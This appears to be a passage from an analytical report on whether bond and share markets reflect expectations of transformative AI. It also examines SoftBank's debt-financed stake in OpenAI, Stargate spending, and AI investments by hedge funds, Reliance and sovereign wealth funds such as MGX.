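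A hypothetical example shows how strongly investors must believe in an AI boom before it noticeably raises bond yields. Suppose consumption normally grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 2, and AI might raise growth to 10 percent starting in ten years. If everyone were certain of the boom, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be about 10.7 percentage points higher than if no one expected it. If everyone gave the boom a 50 percent chance, the yield would be about 2.2 points higher, and at a 10 percent chance, only about 0.34 points. The effect shrinks quickly as the probability falls because the bond's price is an average over possible futures. A payment during the boom is worth almost nothing to people who are already rich, so a 10 percent chance of a boom lowers the price by a little less than 10 percent, and that loss is spread over 30 years.

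In the previous section's example, a 5.7 percent chance of superintelligence was enough to justify a $50 billion campus. The same probability of a boom would raise the 30-year yield by less than 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves bond markets. Low real rates are evidence against a widespread and confident expectation of transformative AI, but they are compatible with the modest probabilities that could lead a careful investor to build.

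Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The academic version of their argument is *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), the June 2026 revision of that paper compares countries and finds that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster. Several earlier studies, often using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

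### Objections to the argument

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them, and an extra dollar would lose its value to them, as the argument for higher rates requires. But if AI created new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people might want to save to buy them, and interest rates need not rise much.

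The argument also assumes that bond buyers will share in the boom. The economist Caleb Maresca dropped that assumption in a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Holders of safe bonds may become poorer as their wages lose value, so they save more.

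A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Since one economist can make modelled rates rise or fall by changing who receives the gains, a low interest rate is weak evidence about AI timelines.

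An investor who thinks long-term rates are too low can bet against 30-year bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. An investor who expects extinction has even less reason to make the bet, unless others recognize the danger while there is still time to spend the winnings.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how interest rates changed when investors received news about AI, rather than at whether rates were high or low. Their 2025 working paper covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

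For each release date, they tracked the yields on ordinary US government bonds and on inflation-protected ones (TIPS) from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after, and over a shorter window of 15 days each way. More than half of the releases fell in 2025, so many windows overlap. They therefore used a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases whose windows include a given day.

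Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Much of the decline came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some models.

To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, a result as extreme as the real one would occur about 4 percent of the time in the shorter window and about 13 percent in the longer one, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A second test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8 and 15 percent. Those results alone would be suggestive at best.

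The evidence is stronger when the releases are split into good and bad news, based on forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. In the shorter window, random dates would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time.

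The result does not depend on any one release, though removing certain combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. It also largely holds after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. It is therefore fairly good evidence that something connected with AI progress moves government bonds, but 30 overlapping events are too few to measure the size of the effect with much confidence.

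### Why good AI news might lower yields

The simple interest-rate argument implies that good news about AI should raise yields, so the fall in yields needs another explanation. In a standard model where everyone shares the economy's gains, the fall would mean that the average release lowered investors' expectations of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth figure adds up to almost 1.5 points a year. Improvements in AI seem unlikely to have made investors that much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

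Bond prices show that investors cannot have been reacting only to a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones.

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors who became more optimistic about AI would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed in the way this theory suggests. The economist Ricardo Caballero's explanation for lower yields is that AI makes wealthy shareholders wealthier, and they save a larger share of their money than other people do, some of it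 in safe bonds. Maresca's 2026 model would also produce falling yields.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers control, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This fits the explanations based on who gets the gains from AI, because open models probably spread those gains more widely. It is harder to square with the government-finances explanation, unless investors expect closed models to produce much more tax revenue.

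PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* cites the study and concludes that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth. PIMCO manages bond funds, whose existing holdings gain value when rates fall.

The study suggests that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. It does not show that they expect superintelligence, because Andrews and Farboodi count any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards as transformative.

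### The higher yields of 2026

樊 reports that US government bond yields rose markedly between spring and autumn 2026. The rise resembles the signal that Chow and colleagues were waiting for, but it has several ordinary explanations and so may not be that signal. Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, before the rise.

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in May that the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds had risen, partly because of geopolitical tensions. Its market contacts were also worried about an oil shock and persistent inflation. By autumn, many of them were worried about government debt. Heavy government borrowing tends to raise yields because the government has to attract more lenders. In Bank of America's September and October surveys, a disorderly rise in bond yields was the tail risk respondents chose most often, with 31 to 33 percent picking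 it. That share fell to 13 percent in November.

Comparing yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would help isolate the effect of expected inflation, which mainly raises yields on ordinary bonds. But government borrowing can raise yields on both. So can building data centres, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with other borrowers for the same savings. AI could therefore raise yields even if no lender expects superintelligence.

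### Why share prices are harder to interpret

A share price reflects both what investors think a company will earn and how much they value money at different times and in different circumstances. Different beliefs can produce the same price. If a share in an AI company costs $100, investors may be confident that ordinary AI products will make it worth $100, or they may see an 80 percent chance that it is worth $50 and a 20 percent chance that superintelligence makes it worth $300, which also averages $100. The price could also be $100 because buyers hope to resell to someone more optimistic, as in Harrison and Kreps's model.

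A stronger belief in superintelligence might not raise share prices, because taxes or competition could take away the profits, and shares would be worthless if humanity went extinct.

AI shares respond to AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked American companies by how closely their recent share returns had followed AI, then compared the top and bottom groups around 29 frontier model releases. The top group outperformed the bottom group by about 1.1 percent in the three days around a release, compared with about 0.3 percent for 36 releases from other developers. A better model could mean that superintelligence is closer, or just that more businesses will pay for AI next year. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, or in the shares of the chip designer Nvidia, so the releases may have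 mostly changed which companies investors preferred.

Near-term profits explain a good part of the high prices. According to 樊, American shares became cheaper over the year to November 2026 relative to analysts' forecasts of the coming year's earnings, because those forecasts rose. Shares are still expensive by historical standards, so hopes for the more distant future may also be raising prices, but the prices don't show what those hopes are.

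### Comparison with forecasts of AI progress

Since autumn 2023, Metaculus forecasters have consistently put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 above 95 percent. If bond investors were equally sure of the growth boom in the invented example, 30-year real yields would be about eight percentage points higher than if they expected no boom, so they probably either expect much less growth from such AI or doubt that it will arrive. Silicon Valley's growth forecasts had not shown up in interest rates by March 2026 either, when Halperin explained why on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

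## SoftBank and other investors who bet openly on superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, who founded and still runs SoftBank, is betting heavily on superintelligence, though bond prices suggest that most investors are not. SoftBank mostly owns stakes in technology companies. He has said for almost ten years that machines will far surpass people, and since 2024 he has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to invest in OpenAI.

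### Son's forecasts

In February 2017, Son told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. At SoftBank's conference in October 2023, he said he expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he described as 10,000 times as intelligent as people, in about 20 years. By SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, he had cut that to ten years, and he told shareholders that he was born to bring ASI about. In Riyadh that October, he named 2035 and said ASI would require $9 trillion of investment.

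His date therefore became about twelve years earlier, with most of the change between October 2023 and June 2024. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in September 2024, after he had made the forecast. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and "10,000 times as intelligent" has no agreed measure. Son also makes these statements to shareholders and investors whose money he needs. But SoftBank Group's annual report (2026) has a chapter called "Toward the ASI Era" directly after the pages on the company's assets and debts, and he has invested on a scale that would be strange if he had made the forecast only to raise money.

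At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, Son said that calling the boom a bubble was "blasphemy against AI" (Tangermann, 2026, *Softbank CEO Who’s Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It’s “Blasphemy*). Earlier that month, he had acknowledged that prices might crash but said a crash would be his best opportunity to invest.

Son sounded more worried in Kyoto on 4 October. He said superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, and that countries would have to build enough trust to control it together. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026) points out that SoftBank's spending had not slowed. The company had paid OpenAI another $10 billion that month. Son's warning was about who controls the technology, and an investor with that concern may want to fund the developers he trusts more quickly.

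### How SoftBank paid for its stake

SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) lists its payments to OpenAI: $2.2 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2025, $32.4 billion in the following year, and three instalments of $10 billion in April, July and October 2026. These total $64.6 billion for about 13 percent of OpenAI.

SoftBank raised some of the money by selling other investments. It sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). CEO Insights Asia reports that it also sold $12.73 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile between June and December 2025, and that it increased a loan against its shares in Arm, the British chip designer it bought in 2016, from $13.5 billion to $20 billion.

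SoftBank borrowed most of the 2026 money in a hurry, then refinanced it over a longer term. In February, it promised OpenAI the last $30 billion. In March, more than 30 financial institutions agreed to provide a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term finance, of up to $40 billion. SoftBank drew $30 billion of it. SoftBank Group announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early.

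By then SoftBank had found other lenders. About 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, nearly $2 billion more than it had first asked for, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). On 24 September SoftBank announced $10 billion and €1 billion in bonds for institutional investors abroad. News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue* calls this the largest simultaneous bond offering in SoftBank's history and says the money was mainly for the October instalment. Constantin calls it the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. The bonds are high yield because S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade.

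Japanese households also lend to SoftBank. Since the 2005 financial year, the company has sold them 10.6 trillion yen of bonds, some named after its baseball team, the Hawks, and has repaid 5.4 trillion yen.

SoftBank's own interest bill was 265.8 billion yen (about $1.7 billion) in the quarter to June 2026, roughly double what it was a year earlier. OpenAI pays no dividend that SoftBank could use to cover that interest.

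The loan most directly tied to OpenAI is a $10 billion agreement from August. Its collateral is the borrower's cash account. Business Standard describes it as a margin loan backed by the OpenAI stake, but Singh, in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, explains that SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares. If the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls far enough, the lenders can still demand more cash or early repayment. SoftBank would then have to find the money just when other lenders were growing nervous about AI.

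### What a fall in OpenAI's value would do to SoftBank

SoftBank judges its debt by a loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. On 30 June 2026 it had 10.81 trillion yen of net debt and 83.11 trillion yen of holdings, so the ratio was 13.0 percent. Its policy is to stay below 25 percent in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency.

The definition makes SoftBank's ratio look somewhat better. It subtracts loans secured on particular shares from both the debt and the holdings, because those lenders can take the shares but cannot pursue SoftBank for any shortfall. It also leaves out part of the hybrid bonds, which rank between ordinary debt and equity. Including both, the June ratio was about 18.5 percent.

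SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $89.6 billion (about 14.6 trillion yen) in June. If that value had halved, SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) would have risen only from 13.0 to 14.3 percent, because Arm made up 60 percent of the holdings. But June was close to a high point. By 5 August Arm's share price had fallen 23 percent, and SoftBank still had two instalments to count.

The table's middle column uses SoftBank's estimates for 5 August and adds the July and October payments, $20 billion in all, to both the debt and the OpenAI stake. The last column also halves Arm's share price, with everything else unchanged and SoftBank bearing the whole loss.

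| Change in OpenAI's value | LTV on 30 June | LTV at August prices, with $20 billion more invested | The same, with Arm's price halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Falls by a third | 13.8% | 20.9% | 29.9% |
| Falls by half | 14.3% | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| Falls to zero | 15.8% | 25.2% | 39.7% |

The new borrowing is counted here as SoftBank's ordinary debt. Under its own method, SoftBank would probably leave out the $10 billion loan linked to OpenAI's shares, which would lower the middle column by a point or two. Its planned purchases of ABB's robotics business and the infrastructure investor DigitalBridge, for about $8.5 billion together, would raise the ratio again.

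SoftBank could survive a collapse at OpenAI alone, but it would be in much more danger if the collapse also brought down Arm's share price. The two are likely to fall together, because Arm's shares rose on the expectation that AI data centres would need more of its processors.

A fall in OpenAI's value would reduce what SoftBank can invest long before it put SoftBank in danger. At August prices, with the last two instalments paid, SoftBank could borrow and invest about $35 billion more before the ratio reached 25 percent. If OpenAI lost half its value, that would shrink to about $17 billion. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so its value comes largely from what investors pay in funding rounds. A disappointing round could therefore halve what SoftBank can spend on data centres, even if Son's own forecast stayed the same.

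### Stargate: announced and completed

In January 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman.

Spread evenly over four years, Stargate's $500 billion would come to about $31 billion a quarter, or more than $170 billion by the end of June 2026. SoftBank spent $6 billion on American power and data-centre assets between April and June 2026. At the end of June, all of its property, plant and equipment, including a Japanese mobile phone network, had a book value of about $26 billion. Adding all of its "other non-current assets", which include advance payments on American projects, brings the total to less than $40 billion.

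SoftBank was always going to own only part of Stargate. The developer Crusoe built the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle leases it to supply OpenAI. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts would cost about $49 billion, including chips, at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt. Oracle and other developers are working on further sites, and OpenAI now uses the name Stargate for most of its computing projects, regardless of who pays for them. No single set of accounts covers these projects, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much of the $500 billion they have spent, but SoftBank's completed share is clearly a small part of that $500 billion.

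Even so, the plans have kept growing. Singh reports that OpenAI has signed long leases for SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio. SoftBank's affiliate SB Energy is to build and own the eight-gigawatt Ohio campus, and OpenAI is to rent it for 20 years. Nvidia is backing the lease. At the same cost per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $330 billion, five times what SoftBank has put into OpenAI. The buildings and power supply alone would cost about $100 billion, far more than SoftBank could borrow within its own limit, so outside lenders will decide how much of the campus gets built.

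To attract tenants, SoftBank's American energy subsidiary also granted warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, under its data-centre leases. By June those warrants were a liability of just over 1 trillion yen, about $6.5 billion.

Some of the early spending has gone wrong. In the quarter to September SoftBank made a net loss of $7 billion, its first in nearly two years, including $3.7 billion of charges after it changed its plans for buying power equipment. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment. An investor who is sure of demand may order turbines before the site plans are settled. This can bring a data centre forward by a year or more, but it can also leave the investor with turbines that don't suit the final plans.

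### What would not have been built without SoftBank

SoftBank's money was hardest to replace in 2025, when it supplied $30 billion of an OpenAI funding round worth up to $40 billion, part of it on condition that OpenAI restructure. Few other investors could have supplied three-quarters of what was then the largest private funding round ever. In the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, SoftBank's $30 billion was only about a quarter of the total, and Amazon promised more.

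OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, SoftBank's $64.6 billion would rent one gigawatt for almost five years. This is close to the most computing capacity that OpenAI could have lost directly without SoftBank's investment, since it assumes that OpenAI spent all the money on computing and that no other investor would have replaced any of it.

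Without SoftBank, other investors would surely have put in something. If they had replaced half of the money SoftBank invested before April 2026 and nine-tenths of the money after that, OpenAI would have been about $20 billion short, enough to rent 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year. Those fractions are guesses, and if OpenAI could easily have found other backers in 2025, the shortfall would be close to zero.

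SoftBank's effect could also be larger than 1.5 gigawatts. Renting a gigawatt for a year costs $13 billion, but building one costs about $41 billion. If lenders financed the construction because of SoftBank's $20 billion, that money made roughly $60 billion of building possible.

The effect on the industry as a whole was probably much smaller. Chips and power equipment were scarce, so if OpenAI had ordered less, Google, Meta or Anthropic could have bought much of what it left. SoftBank's $30 billion for OpenAI in 2026 equals about eleven days of the spending TrendForce expects from nine large cloud companies that year. SoftBank probably changed which laboratory got the computing power, and when, more than how much was built. The main reason to doubt this is that OpenAI's huge orders in 2025 may have pressured its rivals into raising their own budgets, and no one has a good way to measure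 that effect.

### Situational Awareness LP

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his forecast before he raised money to invest. OpenAI dismissed him from his job as a researcher in the spring of 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. It argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that superintelligence could follow soon after, as AI took over AI research. He also expected total AI investment to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027, which looked extravagant at the time. TrendForce now expects nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, although not all of it on AI.

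He then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year. It owned shares in chipmakers, infrastructure and power companies and a stake in Anthropic, and it had smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. Its regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion of American shares and options. Such filings count options at the full value of the underlying shares, so they overstate the money at stake.

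The fund's success is weak evidence for superintelligence, because anyone who merely expected data centres to need a lot of electricity could have bought many of the same shares and done well.

Aschenbrenner's fund also does much less for construction per dollar than SoftBank. When the fund buys a listed share, the money goes to the seller rather than the company. Buying can push the share price up, but Gilchrist and colleagues found that a higher share price adds little to a company's investment. Most of SoftBank's money went to OpenAI itself, which could spend it on computing immediately. Aschenbrenner's essays may well have influenced the pace of construction more than his fund has, if they persuaded people with larger budgets.

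### Reliance and the case from ordinary demand

Reliance Industries, the Indian oil, retail and telecoms conglomerate, plans to spend on a similar scale without betting on superintelligence. In February 2026 its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said that Reliance and its telecoms business, Jio, would invest 10 trillion rupees, about $110 billion, in AI over seven years. The plans include data centres of several gigawatts at Jamnagar in Gujarat.

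Ambani argued that computing power in India is scarce and expensive, and that Jio could make it cheap, as it did with mobile data after 2016. Jio has around 500 million customers to sell to, and Reliance can supply much of the electricity from its own solar farms. In terms of the two-outcome bet, Ambani is relying on a high V(ordinary), since Indians could use much more AI than they do now even if it stopped improving tomorrow.

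Seven-year promises warrant the same caution as Stargate's four-year one. The first stage at Jamnagar was planned at just over 120 megawatts. Spending $110 billion over seven years comes to about $16 billion a year, roughly half of what SoftBank paid OpenAI in 2026. Reliance can also slow down if customers don't come, without conceding that its chairman was wrong about the future of intelligence.

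### Patience, and Son's record

The best argument for conviction investors is that they will hold on when fund managers who follow the herd sell. A new technology may need a decade of funding before it makes a profit, and an investor who is sure of the outcome can keep funding it through a crash.

Son's one great success with a long-term bet was the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. He invested $20 million in it in 2000 and kept the stake through the internet crash, when SoftBank's own shares lost more than 90 percent of their value. The stake was worth more than $50 billion when Alibaba listed in New York in 2014. He later put more than $10 billion into WeWork, which rented out shared offices. SoftBank's investment valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019, but WeWork's attempt to list on the stock market failed that autumn, and it went bankrupt in 2023.

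The two cases are weak evidence about whether Son is right this time. Someone who makes long-shot bets will have many failures and perhaps one enormous success, whether through skill or luck. Son's Vision Funds, which have made hundreds of investments, are a larger sample. By June 2026, the first had gained $26.6 billion on $87.2 billion before costs, which is modest for nine years. The second had gained $21.3 billion on $109.8 billion, but its investments other than OpenAI had lost roughly $20 billion. Tangermann cites a Bloomberg report from May that insiders at SoftBank itself worried that Son was star-struck by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

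SoftBank's patience with OpenAI has also depended on selling other investments early. It sold an earlier large stake in Nvidia in 2019, just before AI made Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Debt limits how long Son can wait for superintelligence. He expects it by 2035, but the $11.87 billion bank loan falls due in 2028. Excluding the September sale, SoftBank's annual bond repayments rise from about 0.6 trillion yen in the year to June 2027 to 1.5 trillion in the year to June 2030. In June, SoftBank had enough cash and undrawn credit to cover two years of these repayments. After that, it needs lenders to renew its debt, and they will be least willing to do so in a crash, when Son says he would like to buy.

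SoftBank's debt gives it a reason to dislike delay. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year while it dealt with safety concerns, and executives at several laboratories called for slower development. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent on the next trading day. A listing would give SoftBank a market where it could sell part of its OpenAI stake, or a firmer price to borrow against. An owner without debts could wait a few more years at little cost, but SoftBank pays interest every quarter.

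## Sovereign wealth funds: returns, national strategy and belief

A sovereign wealth fund invests money that belongs to a state. Unlike SoftBank, which has to pay its lenders while it waits for superintelligence, such a fund usually has little debt and no clients who can ask for their money back. Many governments set up these funds to save oil and gas revenue, and others do so to invest trade or budget surpluses. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 funds, which together held $15.1 trillion in April 2026.

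A government decides what its sovereign wealth fund is for and chooses who oversees it. Norway's finance ministry writes the rules for the country's fund, and the central bank follows them. In Abu Dhabi, members of the ruling family chair the largest funds. A ruler can accept a lower return in exchange for something else the country wants, such as new industries at home or goodwill from the US government. Pension fund trustees generally can't, because they have a duty to their pensioners.

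A state can also withdraw money from its fund, and is most likely to do so when oil income falls. The fund may then have to sell investments at a bad time, even if it seemed able to hold them indefinitely.

### MGX and its outside investors

MGX, one of the companies behind Stargate, is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for the fund to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. The founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign fund with $385 billion, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother.

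In mid-2026, MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion of commitments, against a target of $45 billion. According to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), the commitments came from sovereign funds in the region, global pension funds and other large institutions. Some of those regional funds may belong to Abu Dhabi, so the foreign share could be well below $49 billion. Investors will pay the money over several years, as MGX asks for it. Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *Aletihad* that the fund had invested in 14 companies by the time it closed.

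Outside investors make MGX less patient. A ruler could wait until 2040 for superintelligence, but a pension fund that commits money to a private fund usually expects most of it back within about ten years. In October 2026, MGX's board discussed using some of the company's holdings to give investors cash early, according to WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

### Owning three rivals at once

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. It also helped lead a $30 billion round at Anthropic, joined the $65 billion round that followed, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain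 of about $20 billion at the close on 19 November.

MGX's investment chief says the three companies do different things, with OpenAI having the advantage with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics, Semafor reports. These differences explain only part of MGX's strategy, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for the same business customers.

Owning every rival could also be a hedge. Suppose that if superintelligence arrives, one of the three laboratories will be worth 20 times its present price and the other two will be worth nothing, with each equally likely to win. Without superintelligence, all three will be worth nothing. An investor who puts $3 billion into one laboratory breaks even on average if the chance of superintelligence is 15 percent. An investor who puts $1 billion into each also breaks even at 15 percent, because they are sure to own the winner if there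 is one, but own only a third as much of it.

Spreading the money reduces the risk. If the chance of superintelligence is 30 percent and each of three laboratories is equally likely to win, an investor who picks one has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, compared with 70 percent for an investor who owns all three. MGX's three stakes therefore suggest that it doesn't know who will win and would rather not gamble on it. They are almost no evidence of how likely it thinks superintelligence is. Son's bet on OpenAI requires a view on both who will win and how likely superintelligence is.

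MGX seems to want mainly a good return from a sector it expects to grow, with access to the leading laboratories as a secondary benefit. A state that wants AI for its own economy has reason to be on good terms with whichever laboratory leads, but a token stake in each would probably be enough for that, and MGX has invested repeatedly. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. An investor who was certain of superintelligence would have less reason to worry about the price.

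MGX owns part of all three laboratories and has helped pay for their expansion. Yet in theory it should be less keen than SoftBank on a race between them, because it gains little when one takes customers from another.

### MGX as a landlord

Kruppa and Gardizy report in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* that MGX is the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, a big American operator that an investor group including BlackRock bought for about $40 billion. That money went to buying an existing business, but the buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand it, which does pay for construction. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of about $13 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, excluding chips, the $5 billion would add roughly 0.4 gigawatts before any borrowing.

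Aletihad (2026) lists other MGX projects. MGX is helping to build the Stargate UAE campus through its stake in the operator Khazna. It has also invested in Vantage Data Centers, which is building 2.3 gigawatts for Stargate in Texas and Wisconsin, and it planned to start work in 2026 on a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) describes exclusive talks in September over Stack Infrastructure's sites in the region, which could be worth $25 billion. BlackRock's infrastructure partnership, which MGX has invested in, was one of the bidders.

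The return on these buildings comes from rent, so this part of MGX's portfolio would suit an investor who thinks of AI as an ordinary growing industry.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) focuses on building the domestic economy. In May 2025 it launched an AI company called Humain, which has since agreed partnerships worth about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and the chip designer AMD. Humain has also invested in xAI. But PIF's largest recent deal was buying the video game company Electronic Arts. That deal made up 80 percent of the $36.2 billion that PIF committed in 2025, according to *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*.

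Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital* describes how PIF's governor announced in April 2026 that the fund would cut international investments from 30 percent of its portfolio to 20 percent. The fund's new five-year strategy does not name AI among its six priorities, which range from tourism to the planned city of Neom. These plans leave room for data centres in Saudi Arabia, but they make PIF unlikely to invest much more in American laboratories.

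IE University overstates the Qatar Investment Authority's (QIA) focus on AI when it calls the fund "the AI maximalist". QIA spent $16.6 billion in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, and Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts its AI and digital technology spending that year at about $4 billion, roughly a quarter of the total. The fund has invested in Anthropic, xAI and the data company Databricks, and nine of its 44 deals between July 2024 and December 2025 were in frontier AI, computing infrastructure, robotics or quantum computing.

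The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) prefers infrastructure. In June 2026 it joined Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the power producer Vistra to launch Helix Digital Infrastructure. The partners jointly committed more than $10 billion, so Kuwait is paying only part of it. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, will lead Helix, according to the Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026).

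### Singapore and Norway

Singapore has no oil income to replace, and its two state investors, GIC and Temasek, behave more like very large private investment firms. GIC joined QIA in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 and has a $15 billion American data-centre venture with the operator Equinix. Temasek's investments are smaller, with a median of $170 million, and it is one of the few sovereign investors that often back companies before they are well known.

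GIC's exposure to the Americas rose from 44 percent in March 2024 to 53 percent in March 2026. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), published by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, offers both geopolitical caution and the appeal of American shares and AI as explanations, without favoring either.

Norway's fund is the largest, with $2.1 trillion in March 2026. It mostly holds listed shares, in proportions close to those of a world index, so its large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft reflect the size of those companies rather than its managers' views on superintelligence. The fund can vote at shareholder meetings, but like Aschenbrenner's, it mostly buys existing shares, so it supplies much less money for construction than its size suggests.

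### Why state investors say they invest

Officials most often talk about growth and returns, as an executive at any large asset manager might. MGX's board said the fund's latest investment in OpenAI showed "deep conviction in OpenAI’s growth trajectory", according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). In an announcement from BlackRock, KIA's managing director, Sheikh Saoud Salem Abdulaziz Al-Sabah, called AI infrastructure "an instrumental driver of future growth".

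Diversification away from oil comes up nearly as often. Energy sales have historically supplied between half and nearly 90 percent of Gulf governments' revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 percent of GDP by the end of the decade, and that the UAE wants 40 percent by 2031. The UAE could hardly reach 40 percent without counting much of its ordinary economy as AI. Stargate UAE and Humain fit these targets better than shares in American laboratories, which diversify the state's wealth but create few jobs or companies at home.

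The US government has linked some chip export licences to investment in America, which gives Gulf states another reason to invest there. Officials rarely describe a stake in a laboratory as a way to obtain chips, so it is hard to know how much of MGX's spending this motive explains.

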